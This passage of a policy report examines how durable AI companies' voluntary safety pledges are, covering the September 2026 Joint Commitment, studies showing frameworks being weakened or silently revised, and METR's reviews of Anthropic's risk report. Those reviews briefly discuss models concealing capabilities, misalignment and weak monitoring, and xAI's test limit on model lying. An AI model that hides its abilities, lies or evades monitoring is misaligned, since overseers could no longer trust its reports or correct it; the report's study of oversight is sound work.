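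The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but SB 53 was still in force that autumn. Congress did not act in response to the order either. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as being at an impasse, while Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. States kept passing AI laws, but mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. The order may have discouraged broader laws, but legislators also had other reasons to start with products their voters use.

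A later president could revoke the December order in a day. But if the task force had already persuaded a court that California may not require companies to publish safety frameworks, the president could not reverse that ruling by executive order. Companies' frameworks would then be voluntary pledges again in California.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

In late September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Trump invited the leaders of the biggest AI companies to lunch at the White House, and they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google's parent company, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and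 Trump.

The document begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." It has four points:

1. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and will prevent them from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will have the power to ensure that these controls work.
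3. Independent outsiders will audit the company.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will review reports on the controls.

Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. He also called it "almost like a constitution, in a way," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

All of the six companies except xAI had made promises to Biden in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to sign Biden's commitments but did not sign Trump's. The new promises required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, because both already had similar internal checks.

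Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) sees the agreement as the start of a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He calls it "in many ways a positive step," but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Its supporters can also point out that six companies agreed to it while Congress was stuck. Zuckerberg called it "a start," and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

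The main objection is that the companies promised to supervise themselves. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball also describes the requirements for outside assessment as broad, which could let a company choose an undemanding auditor. Trump's defence of self-policing is in tension with those requirements, because he told reporters it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, which an independent auditor would have to do.

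The promises in the Joint Commitment are at least public, so a consumer or a state attorney general can compare them with what a company does. By contrast, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had called the secrecy around the White House's August framework for testing models "baffling," according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

Little that any company has done since September can clearly be traced to the Joint Commitment. The safeguards OpenAI described in November fit the first two points, but it had begun tightening its controls after its own accidents, before the White House lunch. It also fired its technical contact for METR, an outside auditor, within days of promising independent audits, though it denies that the firing was about safety. A better test would be whether each company publishes a critical audit by someone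 it could not easily dismiss.

### Does a pledge outlast the president who asked for it?

No law requires a company to keep a promise to a president, whether or not that president is still in office. The signatories of the Joint Commitment received nothing in return that would clearly make it a contract. Trump's signature does not change this, and his successor will inherit no right to enforce or revoke the promises.

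A new president can stop asking companies about their pledges, as happened with the 2023 commitments. A president who disliked Trump could do the same with the Joint Commitment, especially because Trump presented it as a personal achievement. The companies would find it easier to drop a promise associated with one politician than one they had made directly to the public.

The testing agreements signed under Biden suggest that a company's promise is more likely to last if it is made to an agency. Officials still had work to do under those agreements when Trump took office, but no agency appears to have a comparable job under the Joint Commitment.

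A future president could give the pledge's four points more force by writing them into government contracts. A company that wanted to sell AI to federal agencies would then have to show its audits, and breaking the pledge would be a breach of contract. Hegseth used the government's buying power to demand that Anthropic loosen its restrictions, and another administration could use it to demand stricter ones. The requirements would last as long as the contract, but a later administration could leave them out of new contracts.

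## How well the pledges have lasted: the measurements

To study how often companies weaken or break their pledges, researchers have scored companies' conduct and compared old and new versions of their safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has also checked some of Anthropic's conclusions about its own risks. All of this work depends heavily on what the companies chose to publish or hand over.

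### Conduct under the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company describes how it secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

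The companies' average score was 53% in the preprint and 52% in the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The researchers give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and the other two companies can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

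Some of these low scores may be too harsh, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Other scores are probably too high. Watermarking averaged 92%, partly because the eight companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions seemed to contradict them.

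The scores do not show that the pledges caused the companies' conduct. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

The scores also don't cover what happened after Trump revoked Order 14110, because the evidence ends on 31 December 2024, 20 days earlier. Scoring the companies again on later evidence would help, but a company that had taken down a web page would lose points even if it was still doing the work. Some scores might rise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft would probably earn it now, because they have similar agreements.

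### Which way the frameworks change

Safety frameworks leave a better record because outsiders can compare each version with the one before. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, published between 2023 and 2026. He counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who carried it out, how firmly the company promised it, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

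Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu's tables list about 536 commitments in the older versions, counting a commitment again each time its document was revised. About 43% of these were weakened, removed or relocated, 14% were strengthened, and 43% did not change materially.

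The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share of changes that weakened a framework to 48%. That would be too generous, since a promise to publish another report does not make up for a lost promise to pause. But the 75% alone could wrongly suggest that the frameworks are only shrinking. Zhu also counted 54 changes as weakenings even though they made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Excluding them lowers the 75% to 70%.

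The companies differ a good deal. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, it weakened, removed or relocated 56 of its 69 commitments and strengthened four. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta's revision that month strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57 new ones.

Meta's revision also shows how much judgement it takes to decide whether a pledge has been weakened. Its old framework said it would not release a model it rated as high-risk. The new one allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Zhu counts this as a weakening, and it does give Meta more room to decide. But Meta could reasonably reply that a model no longer needs a ban once safeguards have made it safe enough.

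Researchers at SaferAI found similar changes by a different method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. A framework combining the best practice any company had adopted for each criterion would have scored 54%.

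Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working, and both lost points:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
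| xAI | Commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | Says it may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Promises to notify law enforcement immediately | Says it may notify law enforcement |

The SaferAI researchers point out that a company might simplify its public text while improving what it does, but that is hard to believe of one change xAI made. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

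SaferAI's researchers scored only what the companies had put in writing and did not judge whether the promised procedures were any good. Their 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework for G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason for some caution about G42's score.

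### The silent revision rate

A company that openly weakens a pledge at least gives critics a chance to object, so Zhu also measured how much a reader could learn from the company's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. He sorted material changes, including additions, into three groups. A change is *announced* if the account reveals what changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what happened to it. It is *silent* if the account does not point to it.

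If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of changes in these groups, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*)/(*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S*/(*A* + *P* + *S*)

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 contained 86 material changes:

| Group | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training whatever its rivals did |
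| Partially announced | 31 | It announced a new schedule for risk reports, but not that a fourfold rise in a model's "effective compute" would no longer trigger a full assessment |
| Silent | 27 | It dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

The strict rate is (27 + 31)/86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27/86, or 31%. Anthropic explained its most important change at length, but it made many smaller changes at the same time that a reader could find only by comparing the old and new texts.

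The results for the eight revisions with some kind of account were close to Anthropic's. Of 392 material changes, 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them, and the average excludes the company that explained least.

A long explanation can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, the longest of the eight, and its strict rate was slightly above average. OpenAI listed twelve changes when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. That left only a clause on outside evaluation that OpenAI could apply at its discretion.

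A marked-up copy showing every edit solves most of this problem, though readers must still work out which edits matter. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked the copy for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic did not fully announce in its written summaries.

Companies were about as likely to point to a weakened commitment as to a strengthened one, but they were vaguer about what they had weakened. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu thinks this fits the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but he does not claim that anyone hid a change on purpose. The people who write such summaries may be keener to describe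 what they have added.

California's SB 53 has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse. But it may not make things better, because it requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, not to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu proposes adding a duty to list them.

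The record is also incomplete for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote for SB 53 and other laws. The framework's list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer available where Anthropic publishes the framework, so he could not check the company's description of the changes.

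### How far to trust the coding

A version of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass through all 710 entries, which cover the older commitments and the additions. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models also ran the later consistency checks. No other person coded the texts independently, so a mistake that Zhu and the models both made could have gone unnoticed. Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic and its competitors is also awkward, although Zhu published the texts and codes so that others can repeat the work.

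The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether a company had fully or only partially announced a change. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models matched Zhu's codes on the announcement question with a score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

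The lenient rate is the least reliable of the main results. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and moved many from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts partially announced entries as silent. If Zhu counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate falls to 49%, because a section counts as announced once the company announces one change in it.

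### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, military work and whistleblower protection. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index excludes the Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses that followed.

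Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, level with Google DeepMind. Meta rose from D to D+, while xAI fell from D to F. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The frameworks don't support that claim for every company. Meta's, for example, still makes release depend on safeguards.

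Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. This fairly describes federal policy, but California and the European Union already had laws covering some of the same commitments.

An overall grade is a poor measure of whether a particular pledge has lasted. Anthropic had a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it gave up its pause pledge in between. Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, so good marks elsewhere can easily hide the loss of one promise. Changes between editions are also hard to interpret, because the Future of Life Institute added two indicators on current harms and reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence,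 which is more a political position than a safety practice.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's risk report

None of these studies could test whether a company that followed its procedures also reached the right conclusion about its models. METR tried to test this for one of Anthropic's regular risk reports. In *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they were concealing, and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knew about was low.

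Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the conclusion that the risk is low could stop being true after the next big improvement in the models, even if Anthropic keeps publishing its reports on time.

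METR saw an internal version of the report, with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Any score based on published documents, including those by Wang and colleagues and SaferAI, could miss similar evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no cuts, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. Even an unused veto matters, because reviewers know about it while they write.

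A second review came out on 5 November on better terms. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and could remove only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

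Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. An outsider could find that change by comparing the two texts, but would need access to Anthropic's data to check whether the company was applying the new threshold correctly. METR's two reviews cover one report by one company, so they cannot show how often such doubts would arise elsewhere.

### Comparing lifespans

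The simplest way to compare pledges with presidential orders is to count the days each one lasted. Anthropic first published its promise to pause on 19 September 2023 and gave it up on 24 February 2026, after 889 days. Order 14110 lasted 448 days, about half as long, and Trump revoked it 400 days before Anthropic gave up its pledge.

The 889-day figure depends on a generous definition of the pledge. On 15 October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy loosened the original promise. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels," and two executives could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classes this as a silent weakening. A promise to pause training in some circumstances remained until version 3.0, so a pause pledge of some kind lasted 889 days. The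 original, stronger promise lasted 392 days, 56 fewer than the order.

Other pledges give very different answers:

| Promise | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge not to build AI weapons | June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | about 2,430 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge in any form | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 | 889 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 448 |
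| Anthropic's pause pledge as first written | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| xAI's limit on how often a model may lie | 20 August 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 314 |

In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on the MASK test with a general statement about acceptable risk, and published no explanation. Someone could pick this example to argue that orders outlast pledges, or Google's to argue the opposite.

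Comparing one pledge with one order proves very little, even if the pair wasn't cherry-picked. If pledges and orders tend to last equally long, a randomly chosen pledge will still outlast a randomly chosen order half the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if the pledge lasted longer in five pairs out of five, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32.

How long Order 14110 lasted also depended more on the election calendar than on the order itself. Biden signed it less than 15 months before the end of his term. If he had signed it on his first day in office and Trump had revoked it on his, it would have lasted 1,461 days, much longer than Anthropic's pledge. The order and the pledge also faced different tests, because the order required companies to report while it was in force, whereas the pledge never required Anthropic to pause.

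Larger samples would solve the problem of chance, but the available ones measure different things. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoke about 11% of orders during the next full presidential term. Comparing this with Zhu's 75% doesn't show that pledges are far more fragile, because the 11% is the share of whole orders that a president formally ended within a fixed period, while the 75% is the share of changes that went in one direction. Zhu could count changes only where a company had revised its framework, and the versions he compared were between ten days and about two years apart.

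The comparison changes a lot when pledges and orders are judged by the same standard. All seven companies in Zhu's comparison still had a framework after their revisions, so no framework failed if survival only means that the document still exists. Within those documents, the revisions weakened, removed or relocated 43% of commitments. An order can also lose much of its force while it formally survives, if later orders amend it or agencies stop carrying it out, and the 11% figure would not include that.

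A fair comparison would follow individual duties from the day a president or company announced them until someone weakened or ended them. It would include duties still in force, because leaving them out would make both presidential and company duties look shorter-lived than they are. It would also compare duties that are about equally hard to keep. Otherwise, it might only show that a promise to publish a report lasts longer than a promise to stop training a model, whoever made it.
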